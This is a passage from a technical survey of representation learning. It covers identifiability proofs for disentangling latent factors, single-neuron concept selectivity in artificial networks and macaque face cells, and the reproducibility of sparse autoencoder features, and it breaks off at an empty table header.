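Physics experiments often reveal hidden properties without altering them. In *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations*, Muñoz-Gil, Nautrup and colleagues (2026) consider an object with mass m and charge q. Its weight depends only on m, and the force on it in a fixed electric field depends only on q. They look for a code that predicts each experiment's outcome from as few units as possible.

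If the experiments are weighing, measuring the electric force, and doing both, every such code separates the mass m from the charge q. Without the separate electric measurement, (m, m + q) works as well as (m, q), because the only experiment that requires q also requires m. The theorem generalises this by showing that the factors several experiments share are separate from the rest, while factors that no overlap between experiments isolates can stay mixed.

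They trained a VAE with a second encoder, which receives the chosen experiment and adds noise to the units that the experiment does not need. In a simulation with a collision and an electric field, the model learned mass m and the ratio q/m instead of m and charge q. This is correct for these experiments because an object's path in an electric field depends on q/m. Isolating q would take a different experiment. The factors that a model can recover depend on what someone can do to the system. Higgins and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent could find the natural factors by acting.

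### Factors that touch different pixels

Other proofs restrict the decoder. *Mechanistic Independence* defines factors by how they change the observations, so its results hold even when the factors are statistically dependent. In the simplest case, each factor changes its own set of pixels, as two objects in separate parts of a picture do. If no factor can be split further in this way, any learned decoder with the same property recovers the factors as blocks, so a one-dimensional factor gets its own unit. A looser version lets the sets of pixels overlap, as long as neither contains the other, but it also needs conditions on the sparsity of the learned decoder.

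Lighting breaks even the looser condition because it changes every pixel, so its set contains all the others. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) require only that no two factors have exactly the same set, which they call a footprint. Their method starts from LeJEPA, a network that learns to give similar codes to successive observations without reconstructing them. By an earlier theorem, LeJEPA recovers the factors up to a rotation if they are independent, normally distributed and change at the same rate.

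That rotation can't be detected from the code's distribution, but it can be detected from which pixels each factor affects. Suppose factor A affects pixel 1, and factor B affects pixels 1 and 2, giving three connections between factors and pixels. After a rotation that mixes A and B, each new axis generally affects both pixels, giving four connections. Choosing the rotation with the fewest connections therefore recovers A and B, up to order and sign. If both factors affected both pixels, there would be four connections before and after the rotation, so this method would leave the factors mixed.

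The argument also requires that mixing the factors not cancel their effects on a pixel. If pixel 1 were A + B, for example, it would not change along the direction A − B, so mixing the factors would remove a connection. Zheng and colleagues therefore assume that these effects vary across observations in ways that no fixed weighting can cancel.

In practice, DSReg works on a finished network:

1. The program picks a set of anchor points among the codes.
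2. Around each anchor, it fits a linear regression that predicts the observation from the code.
3. It finds the rotation that minimises the summed absolute size of all the regression weights.

In synthetic tests, DSReg recovered the factors almost perfectly when their footprints differed, even by one observed variable. When two factors had identical footprints, it found the plane they span but not their separate axes within it, as the theory predicts. With encoders trained on the pixels of rendered scenes, DSReg matched a rotation fitted using the true factors, while principal component analysis and independent component analysis left the factors nearly as mixed as before.

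Distinct footprints may be rarer in pictures than one might expect, because a footprint includes every pixel that a factor affects in any picture. If a disc can appear anywhere, its position and its hue both affect every pixel in one picture or another, so their footprints coincide. The practical method measures the sizes of effects as well as their number, which may help with such factors, but the theorem does not cover them. All the tests used simulated or rendered data.

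DSReg is also an example of the third view. The network spreads the factors across its units, and a later step separates them without losing information, because a rotation can be undone.

### How proofs without labels escape the impossibility theorem

LeJEPA needs no labels, but it receives pairs of successive observations. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* uses single, unlabelled observations. It avoids the impossibility theorem by restricting the decoder so that, at every point, changing different factors changes the observation in perpendicular directions.

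The theorem's counterexample shows how the restriction helps. Suppose the disc's position and size are uniformly distributed and change the picture by equal amounts in perpendicular directions. The theorem's two entangled variables fit the data as well as position and size do. But where position is 0.84 and size is 0.5, the directions in which they move the picture are about 118 degrees apart, which violates the restriction.

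Recovering single factors requires more than perpendicular effects, because two normal factors with equal variance and equal, perpendicular effects can be rotated into new factors with the same properties. The proof for independent factors therefore allows at most one normal factor. The proof for dependent factors requires a bounded range in which every combination of values can occur. Both proofs also place technical conditions on the decoder, including one that rules out variation that appears only when several factors change together. Under these conditions, each factor is recovered separately.

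The study tested this by training 720 normalising flows (invertible networks that learn a probability distribution) on synthetic data built to meet the assumptions, with three, six or nine factors. All the models fitted the data about equally well. Those trained without a penalty for non-perpendicular effects failed to recover the factors, while those trained with it often recovered them almost perfectly, whether or not the factors were independent.

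Another test let a β-VAE's encoder add correlated noise, removing the restriction to uncorrelated noise. The average DCI disentanglement score over ten seeds fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D. This agrees with Rolínek and colleagues' explanation of why a VAE's latent axes often line up with the true factors.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, assume instead that the decoder turns equal changes in the factors into nearly equal changes in the picture. An autoencoder that shares this property and reconstructs its input perfectly will approximately recover the factors, up to a rotation. If the factors are also independent and not normally distributed, linear ICA can undo the rotation. On four data sets, adding ICA to a plain autoencoder raised its average modularity score from 0.39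 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for a β-VAE. Its compactness score was lower than the β-VAE's (0.40 against 0.55), and the researchers used labels to choose the settings.

Hue and size show how this assumption can fail. Gupta and colleagues point out that changing an object's hue alters every pixel it covers, while changing its size alters only pixels near its edge. The ratio of hue's effect to size's effect grows with the square root of the object's width, so no fixed choice of units makes the two effects equal at every size. Their method, FactoMap, handles this by arranging its prototypes on a cone, whose circumference grows with size just as the effect of hue does. But a designer has to supply the cone, and so must know in advance how the effect of hue depends on size.

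*Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a method that finds factors separately around each data point, so a factor need not keep one meaning across the whole data set. Riemannian ICA uses the data's probability density and a rule for measuring distances, which can come from a trained encoder. From these it finds directions along which the density separates into independent parts, to a second-order approximation. Given the true density and distances, it recovered known sources on several curved spaces. The distance rule adds information that the impossibility theorem leaves out, but this is not always enough. For two independent normal factors with equal variance and ordinary distances, every pair of perpendicular directions qualifies, so the method still cannot identify the original pair.

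### Whether anyone can check the assumptions

The main objection to these proofs is that their conditions concern things nobody observes. We would already need to know the factors of a photograph to check that they have perpendicular effects or distinct footprints. Nelson and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier proof for self-supervised learning, whose condition on the alterations is impossible to validate without the true factors. They admit that their own condition on the decoder is also difficult to test.

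Experimenters can avoid part of the problem by setting the conditions themselves. Smith chooses and records the strengths, so nobody has to guess whether they vary. An experimenter also knows which measurement produced which outcome. But control is rarely complete. When Muñoz-Gil and colleagues added a strong external magnetic field to their simulation, the outcomes of both experiments depended on both mass and charge, and the two units mixed these properties. The model still predicted the outcomes well, so checking its predictions would not have revealed the mixing.

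Some consequences of the assumptions are easier to check than the assumptions themselves. If a method determines the factors, separate training runs should give the same code, apart from the allowed changes. Nelson and colleagues call this agreement between runs statistical identifiability, and they call agreement with the true factors structural identifiability. They compared pairs of separately trained large models. For masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of a picture, ICA removed nearly 60% of the mismatch that the best possible rotation could remove. Disagreement between runs is evidence against recovery, but agreement is only weak evidence for it, since all the runs could share the same wrong axes.

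The conditions also need not hold exactly. Zheng and colleagues prove that small errors in the estimated effects cause only small errors in the axes, and Nelson and colleagues' guarantee weakens gradually as distances become more distorted. The results on the robot videos also suggest this. These findings make the theorems more relevant to real data, but the error bounds contain constants that depend on the unknown factors, so a user cannot calculate how far off a particular code is.

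The remaining option is to test whether the recovered axes behave as separate factors should. Nelson and colleagues did this with OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope pictures of cells. These pictures vary with both the biology of the cells and the batch in which a laboratory processed them. A classifier had to detect, in batches it had not seen, whether a gene had been disrupted. Averaged over six genes, the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect detection) was 0.69 for the original code, 0.72 after rescaling the code to equal variances, and 0.73 after ICA had also rotated it. Using a random rotation instead of ICA's gave 0.70.

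ICA's axes were therefore better than arbitrary ones, and they also concentrated the useful information in fewer units. But the gain over rescaling alone was small, and nobody has a list of the true biological factors to compare the axes with.

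## When trained networks and brains give a concept its own neuron

Most neural networks learn a task, such as naming objects or predicting the next word, without being rewarded for separating factors. Like brains, they still develop some neurons that respond to one recognisable concept and many that don't. Studies of both show which of the three codes arises when nobody imposes one: a neuron per concept, a block of neurons per concept, or neurons that concepts share.

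### Rotating a layer of an image network

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared every unit in a layer with a long list of concepts. They studied convolutional networks, in which a unit (also called a filter) scans the picture and produces a map with one activation per position. Their image collection, Broden, has labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, and most of the labels mark exact pixels. The test works as follows:

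1. For each unit, the program finds the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the whole collection.
2. In each picture, it marks the region where the unit exceeds this threshold.
3. It compares these regions with the pixels labelled as a concept. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the area that at least one of them covers.
4. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04.

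This cutoff is lenient, because two equal-sized regions meet it if they share about 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues found that other cutoffs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. They also asked people to judge the labels for the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network. Among the units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people.

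Finding detectors does not prove that the units are special, because any direction in activation space might match some concept. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had reported no difference between single units and random combinations of units. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the layer's 256 units, much as code 3 rotates code 2. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and by less with smaller rotations. The network's own axes were therefore much closer to nameable concepts than random axes were.

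The alignment also depended on how the network was built. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, left accuracy about the same but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training. Widening the layer from 256 to 768 units produced detectors for more concepts, but widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 added few more. So a shortage of units is probably not the only reason some concepts lack a detector. Detecting more concepts may not be necessary for recognising places, or the network may have learned some that are missing from Broden.

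### Most concepts use several filters

The unit that best detects dogs can still miss most dogs. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, therefore started with each concept and learned a weighted sum of all the filters in a layer to detect it. They then compared this sum with the best single filter on new pictures. The weighted sum was at least as good at marking the concept's pixels for 91.6% of concepts in AlexNet's first layer and 75.7% in its fifth.

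This comparison favours the weighted sum because a single filter is a special case of it, so the weighted sum should score lower only when training goes wrong. Most of the cases where it scored lower involved concepts with few training pictures or very small objects. The size of the improvement is more informative than which method scored higher. Combining filters raised scores two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels, and five- to sixfold in networks trained without them.

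The number of filters needed varied with the concept and the task. Detecting whether a picture contained a concept required about 15 filters for scenes, while results for most other categories kept improving up to about 50. For marking the concept's pixels, 8 filters were enough for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

Concepts also shared filters. About 15% of the filters in the first layer were each the best single filter for at least 20 concepts. Some sharing was unavoidable, because the test had more than ten concepts for every filter in that layer. A shared filter can also represent a single coherent concept that the list of labels lacked. For example, one filter in the fifth layer responded to sheep, horses and cows, and seems to detect the torso of a farm animal.

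*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three models. It compares human concepts with units that it calls atoms. Combinations of atoms matched the concepts much better than the best single atoms did. More complex concepts tended to need more atoms, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.93.

### Neurons for French and for "social security"

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used sparse probes, which are linear classifiers limited to at most k neurons, to look for concepts in language models. They tested more than 100 concepts in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The neurons are in the models' multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately.

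Many neurons in early layers responded to many unrelated phrases, although on a narrower range of text each had seemed to detect a single compound word, such as "social security", almost perfectly. Three neurons in one layer could still identify "social security" together. Suppose each neuron has an activation of 1 for every phrase it responds to. If "social security" is the only phrase that activates all three, only that phrase has a total of 3. In the model, the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from all other word combinations in the data. This is an easy case of superposition, because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so the neurons never have to represent two at once.

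Middle layers contained neurons that seemed dedicated to one broad context, such as French text, patent documents or code in the programming language Go. One of them responded to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages.

It is hard to prove that a neuron responds to only one concept. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, yet such titles caused fewer than half of its activations. The rest came from section titles, which were too rare in the test data to lower the score. Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a concept is in superposition because several neurons represent it. A model could represent "living female soccer player" with three neurons that each respond to just one of those properties.

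Larger models gave some concepts their own neurons and split others more finely. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of model size without a list of concepts. They matched neurons between separately trained models, pairing two neurons if each was the other's closest match by correlation. In language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion, the number of matched neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the matched share falls by about 60%.

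The matched neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the others remained less selective. Dravid and colleagues explain this as competition for a limited number of neurons. In their account, the most useful concepts each get their own neuron in every model, while the many less useful ones share neurons in ways that differ between models. A larger model would then have more neurons with one concept each, but even more shared ones.

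### A search in a model for tables

Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, ran a similar search on TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The title refers to an old name for a neuron that responds only to one concept, such as a person's grandmother. The tables described visits to an emergency department, and the concepts were codes for medical diagnoses. For neuron i and concept j, they calculated

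- surprisal = −ln(share of neurons that carry at least as much information about j as i does)
- selectivity = surprisal for j / sum of the neuron's surprisals for all concepts

A neuron that stands out for only one concept has a selectivity near 1. Most neurons were neither salient nor selective. The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a last-layer neuron paired with the code for congenital malformations. The best neuron-concept pairs were statistically significant for two of the four prediction tasks, and Knauer and Rodner conclude that they found no grandmother cells. The positive results need caution because surprisal depends only on rank, and some neuron ranks first for every concept even if it carries very little information about it.

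### How separation changes with depth

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, measure the region that a concept occupies in activation space, regardless of which neurons are involved. They fit a capsule to the codes of 50 examples. Its axis is the average direction of the codes, its width is the largest angular distance from that axis, and its inner and outer limits are the lengths of the shortest and longest codes. They then test equal numbers of new examples with and without the concept. The separation score is the share of examples inside the capsule that have the concept, so 0.5 means no separation.

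Average scores for 1,000 visual concepts ranged from only 0.50 to 0.55 across the parts of several vision and vision-language models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, the average was 0.79 for groups of related words and 0.57 for human-annotated meanings.

Separation rose markedly in the last layers of several image encoders, but in the language model it generally fell with depth, and it fell most for groups of words. Tang and colleagues connect this decline with depth to earlier findings that a word's identity is most explicit in early layers.

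The low visual scores may be partly due to the shape of the capsule. One unusual example can make the capsule much wider, and it also covers any gap between clusters. In one layer of CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, the codes for "stripes" formed two clusters at different distances from the axis.

The score also doesn't measure whether a concept has its own neuron, because rotating the code leaves all angles and lengths unchanged. So Tang and colleagues' results are compatible with Gurnee and colleagues', because an early layer can keep words in separate regions even if each of its neurons responds to many phrases.

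### Why non-negative neurons specialise

If a rotation leaves a network's accuracy unchanged, something other than accuracy must favour particular axes. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that two constraints on brains do this: neurons cannot fire at negative rates, and firing uses energy. Artificial networks often have similar constraints, because ReLU outputs are never negative and training often penalises large weights.

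Suppose two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, each vary uniformly between −1 and 1. A neuron that stores e₁ needs an offset of 1 to avoid negative values. Its energy, the average of its squared activation, equals its variance plus its squared mean, or 1/3 + 1 ≈ 1.33. Two such neurons, one for each factor, use 2.67 in total.

Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes the neurons store (e₁ − e₂)/√2 and (e₁ + e₂)/√2. Both values can fall to −1.41, so each neuron needs an offset of 1.41. The variances are still 1/3, but each neuron now uses 1/3 + 2 = 2.33 units of energy, and the pair uses 4.67. Mixing the factors takes more energy because the offset has to cover the case where both factors are at their extremes at once.

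Whittington and colleagues prove that, among linear, non-negative codes with the same total variance, those that use the least energy have neurons that each respond to at most one factor. The proof holds for any number of independent factors with the same variance and range. A second theorem requires the code to predict data in which the factors are linearly mixed, instead of fixing the code's total variance.

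Neither theorem limits the number of neurons per factor. Four copies of a neuron, each at half the activity, use as much energy as the original and can have the same effect on the next layer. The theory therefore predicts that each factor has its own block of one or more neurons.

In small linear networks with six mixed factors, the factors separated only when Whittington and colleagues imposed all three of non-negativity, a penalty on activity and a penalty on weights. A penalty that favours sparse activity did not separate them. When the input was a nonlinear mixture, deep networks mixed the factors in early layers and separated them in later ones. Non-negativity also helped the β-VAE, raising its mutual information gap on Shapes3D.

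### Four theorems about classifiers

Whittington and colleagues' proofs assume that the code is a linear function of the factors. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) instead derive this linearity from training a classifier. They also study networks with too few units.

In their model, latent variables z₁, …, z_n determine each input through an unknown invertible function. The probability of label y is proportional to exp(w_y · z), where w_y is a list of weights. The network turns the input into a code h(z) with m units and predicts labels by a rule of the same form, with its own weights u_y. Let n′ be the number of independent weighted sums of the latents that affect the labels. It can be smaller than n. The four theorems describe the best code in different cases:

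| Units | Further conditions | Best code |
|---|---|---|
| m ≥ n′ | none | linear in the latents, as far as the classifier reads it |
| m < n′ | mild technical ones | generally nonlinear |
| m = n = n′ | non-negative latents and units, least energy | one neuron per latent |
| m ≥ n′ | sparse latents, spark condition | shared neurons that determine every latent |

**Enough units.** The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of labels y and k is (w_y − w_k) · z, which is linear in the latents. A perfect classifier has to reproduce this ratio, so

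(u_y − u_k) · h(z) = (w_y − w_k) · z

for every pair of labels. The part of the code that affects the predictions must therefore be linear in the latents, however complicated the pictures are. This recovers the latents only up to a linear map, and only those weighted sums that matter for the labels.

If the number of units, m, is smaller than n′, no code can match all the probabilities, and the best code is generally nonlinear. Zhou and Klindt tested this with n′ = 8. A nonlinear encoder made better predictions than a linear one with 2, 4 or 6 units, and both were nearly perfect with 8 or 10.

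The third theorem covers data in which the label comes first, as when someone decides to write a 7 and then draws it. Each label has its own exponential distribution for every latent, so latents are never negative. Each neuron's activation is a positive multiple of one latent if the activations are also non-negative, their variance is fixed, and the network uses the least possible energy.

The reason resembles Whittington and colleagues' argument. Suppose two latents are independent given the label, and each has a mean and variance of 1. A neuron that copies one of them has an energy of 1 + 1² = 2. A neuron that stores (z₁ + z₂)/√2 has the same variance but a mean of √2, so its energy is 1 + (√2)² = 3. Storing the difference (z₁ − z₂)/√2 would lower the mean to zero but produce negative activations.

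**Shared neurons.** In the fourth case, the latents come first and someone then labels the picture. The labels may depend on many latents through a smaller number of weighted sums. If at most k latents are active at once and the matrix of these sums has a spark greater than 2k, the network's code also has this property and therefore determines every latent.

This helps explain why sparse autoencoders can work but does not guarantee that they will, because an autoencoder also has to discover the matrix. In synthetic tests, a sparse decoder trained with the true latents recovered them almost perfectly. Without the true latents, dictionary learning reached a mean correlation coefficient of about 0.86 when one latent was active, and did notably worse when more were.

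All four theorems assume that training finds the best possible solution. The third also requires exactly as many units as latents, and nobody can count the latents behind a set of photographs. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, the link between neurons and latents held under moderate violations of several other assumptions but became much weaker when latents could be negative. Some language models violate a further condition, that activations are never negative, because each of their neurons multiplies two signals whose product can be negative.

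### Single neurons in the macaque brain

*Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021) compares the latents of β-VAEs with recordings of 159 neurons in two macaques. The neurons were in a face-selective area of the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. The animals saw 2,100 photographs of faces, and the models were trained on mirror images of nearly the same set.

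The alignment score comes from a sparse regression that predicts each neuron's firing from all of a model's latents. The score is high when one latent receives most of the weight. β-VAEs scored higher than every alternative, including ordinary VAEs, principal components, a large face-recognition network and a handcrafted model of faces. Among 400 β-VAEs, the more disentangled models also had better alignment, with a correlation of 0.96.

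In a test similar to the AlexNet rotation test, Higgins and colleagues replaced the recorded neurons with random weighted averages of them. Alignment fell sharply, so the neurons' own axes mattered, as AlexNet's did.

A β-VAE's decoder could reconstruct new faces from just 12 neurons, each matched to one latent. The reconstructions looked better than those from a plain autoencoder, which needed 30 neurons, and at least as good as those from an ordinary VAE, which needed 27.

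Single latents account for only part of the neurons' behaviour. Only about 10% of the neurons had a single latent that explained more than half as much of their variance as all 50 units of the handcrafted model did. The latents were also sometimes hard to name. When 300 people chose labels from a list, an average of 32% agreed on the most popular label for a latent, compared with 12% expected by chance.

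Several neurons also had similar preferences, so even subsets of the real neurons did not reach the maximum alignment score with the full population. This suggests that a few neurons encode each factor, rather than exactly one. The recorded neurons were chosen because they responded strongly to faces, so they may not be typical of the cortex.

Other brain areas seem to mix factors. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues described mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex, where neurons respond to combinations of the variables in a task. Nonlinear mixing can be useful. Suppose an animal should act only when exactly one of two signals, A and B, is present. No weighted sum of a neuron for A and a neuron for B is high only in those cases. If a third neuron, AB, fires only when both signals are present, the weighted sum A + B − 2AB is 1 when the animal should act and 0 otherwise. A code that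 only rotates the factors, like code 3, lacks this benefit because any weighted sum of its units is also a weighted sum of the original factors.

Whittington and colleagues argue that separate neurons arise when the variables in a task are independent. They modelled rodents that must keep track of their location and approach objects. When the objects appeared in different places in different contexts, the model developed one group of neurons resembling grid cells, which respond to location, and another resembling object-vector cells, which respond to position relative to an object. When the variables depended on each other, the groups did not separate. This could explain why the firing patterns of real grid cells shift towards rewards in some experiments but not in others.

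Zhou and Klindt tested for separated factors in a different way. If individual neurons recover the same latents in two systems, the most interpretable neurons in one should have the closest counterparts in the other. They correlated an automated interpretability score for each neuron with the strength of its best match in the other system. The correlation was positive for all 12 comparisons between four vision networks, and weaker but positive for language models.

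The macaque evidence is much weaker. With 110 neurons from one animal and 58 from another, the correlation was 0.158 in one direction (p = 0.099) and 0.135 in the other (p = 0.31). Neither is significant at the 5% level, and the larger correlation accounts for only 2.5% of the variance.

### Matching a concept and using it

A neuron can track a concept without having much influence on how the network handles it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by fixing the French neurons in their models at zero. In the smallest model, prediction error on French text rose by 8%. In the largest, which has about 40 times as many neurons, it rose by only 0.2%, perhaps because other neurons carry much of the same information. Correlating the neurons' activity with French text would not have revealed this difference.

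A neuron can also match a latent indirectly. If older people in a set of photographs tend to have shorter hair, a neuron that responds to hair length will correlate with a latent for age. The match between β-VAEs and macaque neurons doesn't show how the brain learned its code. Higgins and colleagues call disentangling a plausible learning objective for the visual brain, but Whittington and colleagues obtain selective neurons by keeping activity non-negative and minimizing energy use, without a β-VAE's penalty.

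Interventions provide stronger evidence. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, left the top ones unchanged, and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the model's preference almost completely. Replacing the activations of those 200 instead removed nearly all of it.

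Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller than circuits made of neurons. Earlier comparisons favoured the features partly because, instead of the neurons' activations, they used the outputs of MLP layers, where a matrix has already mixed those activations. Using the activations themselves made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) adds that many features of transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to imitate an MLP layer, are nearly single neurons.

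Even in a small circuit, a single neuron may encode more than one concept. Arora and colleagues' main test used short sentences built from four templates, and a neuron that helps produce "are" in those sentences may respond to something unrelated in other text.

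## Whether separated features are stable and can be controlled one at a time

If concepts share neurons, separating them requires a second model, usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same concepts. Otherwise, the list of concepts depends on the SAE's random starting point as well as on the network. If an SAE feature represents one concept, changing the feature should change only that concept. Experiments since 2025 have found problems with single features in both respects.

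### Two SAEs, one set of activations

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and received the same text in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights.

Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is its dictionary entry. Features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7 (an angle of at most 46 degrees).

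By this test, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the features without a counterpart are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automated test. Its closest available match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10, so someone who trained only the other SAE could have missed the concept. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the concepts a model uses.

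Overlap depends heavily on the type of SAE and its settings. It was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for Top-K SAEs. It fell as the dictionary or the number of active features grew, and rose with longer training. Earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs found more than 90% of features in common. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with 64 active features, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256.

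The same study used six statistics from a single training run to predict which features would recur in other runs. The predictions had an area under the ROC curve of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for predictions based only on how often each feature was active. A researcher could therefore flag features that are unlikely to recur without training more SAEs.

Percentages from different papers are hard to compare because their tests differ. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses two such tests. The first counts a feature if its decoder vector has a similarity above 0.7 with at least one vector in the other SAE. The second is stricter and also requires the encoder and decoder pairings to agree.

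### Features that split or absorb one another

The features an SAE learns also depend on the size of its dictionary. In a larger SAE, several narrower features may replace one broad feature, an effect called feature splitting. For example, a small SAE might have one feature for punctuation, while a larger one might have separate features for commas and full stops. Both sets of features describe the text correctly, but they divide it into concepts differently.

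Feature absorption is more troublesome. Chanin and colleagues (2024), whose work Paulo and Belrose summarise, found that a general feature, such as "starts with the letter L", can fail to activate when a more specific one, such as "lion", is active.

Pressure for sparsity can explain why a specific feature absorbs part of a general one. Suppose the activation for "lion" is g + l, where g is the direction for words that start with L, l is the direction for the animal, and the two are perpendicular and have length 1. Two separate features each need an activation of 1, so the L1 penalty applies to a total of 2. A single dictionary entry of length 1 along g + l needs an activation of only √2, about 1.41. In a Top-K SAE, the single entry also frees one of the K places. The "lion" feature therefore encodes the first letter too, and anyone who uses the general feature to find words that start with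 L will miss "lion".

Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason separately trained SAEs differ, because longer training increases absorption but makes the SAEs more alike.

### Groups that recur when single features do not

When a feature of one SAE doesn't recur in another, the second SAE may have missed that part of the activations or represented it with different axes. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 96 Top-K SAEs trained on a layer of GPT-2. For each feature of one SAE, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder vector with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had such a vector, and unstable if at most 5% did.

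They then repeated the comparison for other types of SAE:

| SAE type | Active features | Variance reconstructed | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Top-K | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary for several values of K at once, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. At these settings, the dictionary types that reconstructed the activations better had fewer stable features. More training improved stability, but about 8% of the Top-K features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

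Removing unstable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features. Automatic descriptions of unstable features were also more often about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the descriptions of stable features.

The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but together they covered nearly the same subspace in every SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data made from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty of the directions were unrelated, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, while the directions in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. The plane itself was much more consistent across SAEs than the axes they found within it.

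The plane of the hue circle likewise has no special pair of axes, which supports Bhalla and colleagues' advice to interpret groups of features together. In GPT-2, however, the subspace of the unstable features has an effective dimension about 60% as large as the layer's. That is far too large for a block representing one concept, so the group is stable but not yet interpretable. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that ambiguous axes may not explain every unstable feature.

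Stability is still a useful check on interpretations. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, had few stable features. Some features nevertheless had descriptions that scored well in automated tests, so a convincing description alone is weak evidence that the network uses a concept.

### The same dictionary can give different codes

Xiangchen Song and colleagues argued in 2025 that Top-K SAEs can be fairly consistent, as measured by the average similarity of their matched dictionary entries. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) reply that two SAEs can have the same dictionary and still differ in which concepts they mark as active, so a consistent dictionary is not enough.

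Suppose a dictionary has four entries in a plane: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two entries. It is also the sum of the last two, each multiplied by 5/7. Both decompositions are exact and use two features, but they share none. An L1 penalty would favor the second because its feature activations are smaller, whereas the training objective of a Top-K SAE with K = 2 would favor neither.

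Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, any accurate encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different features on some inputs. The theorem doesn't show that trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have such dictionaries, so the researchers also compared SAEs trained from different random seeds.

Once the dictionaries of two SAEs are matched, their code overlap on an input is the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in at least one. For Top-K SAEs on Pythia-160M, the average dictionary similarity was 0.81, but the code overlap was only 0.40. With 40 active features in each SAE, an overlap of 0.40 means that about 23 features are active in both.

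Nelson and colleagues then made three changes, one after another:

- They allowed negative activations, so one dictionary entry can represent both a direction and its opposite.
- They added a penalty that pushes entries likely to be active together towards perpendicular directions.
- They replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its answer in five steps.

Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

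| SAE | Artificial data: dictionary similarity | Artificial data: code overlap | Pythia-160M: dictionary similarity | Pythia-160M: code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
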